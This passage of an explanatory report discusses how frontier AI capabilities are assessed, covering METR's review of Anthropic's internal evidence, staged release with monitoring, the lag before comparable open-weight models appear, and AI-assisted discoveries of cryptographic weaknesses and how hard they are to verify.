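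Outside experts can instead inspect a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't check, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

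Companies can also monitor how people use a model after release and widen access in stages, as OpenAI planned for Astra. Monitoring can catch abilities that no test anticipated, but only after someone has used them, and only while the company runs the model. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. On that measure, the leading companies have about four months to monitor an ability before anyone can download a similarly capable model and run it unobserved.

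### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a key. Until recently, tests seemed to show that language models couldn't match human researchers in this field, according to the website Human Progress.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two advances made with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. Human Progress estimates that this attack is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work. Neither result affected systems in use.

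In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for resisting quantum computers use different mathematics and aren't affected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027.

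The statement doesn't name the algorithms or any benchmark, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a published test would have given a warning. AISI's short tasks include cryptography, but the published expert-level averages combine it with other hacking skills. Those tasks also have known answers, while the companies' researchers found weaknesses that nobody had reported. The companies say they test models' cryptographic ability before release, so the discovery came from testing this skill directly.

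It is less clear whether this is an isolated strength. The weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying the algorithms, so strong results on mathematics tests may have been an indirect sign of that strength, though they would not have shown which algorithms were at risk.

Checking a discovery can also be hard. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. Confirming a subtler speed-up like the AES result is harder. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to check that it proves the right statement.
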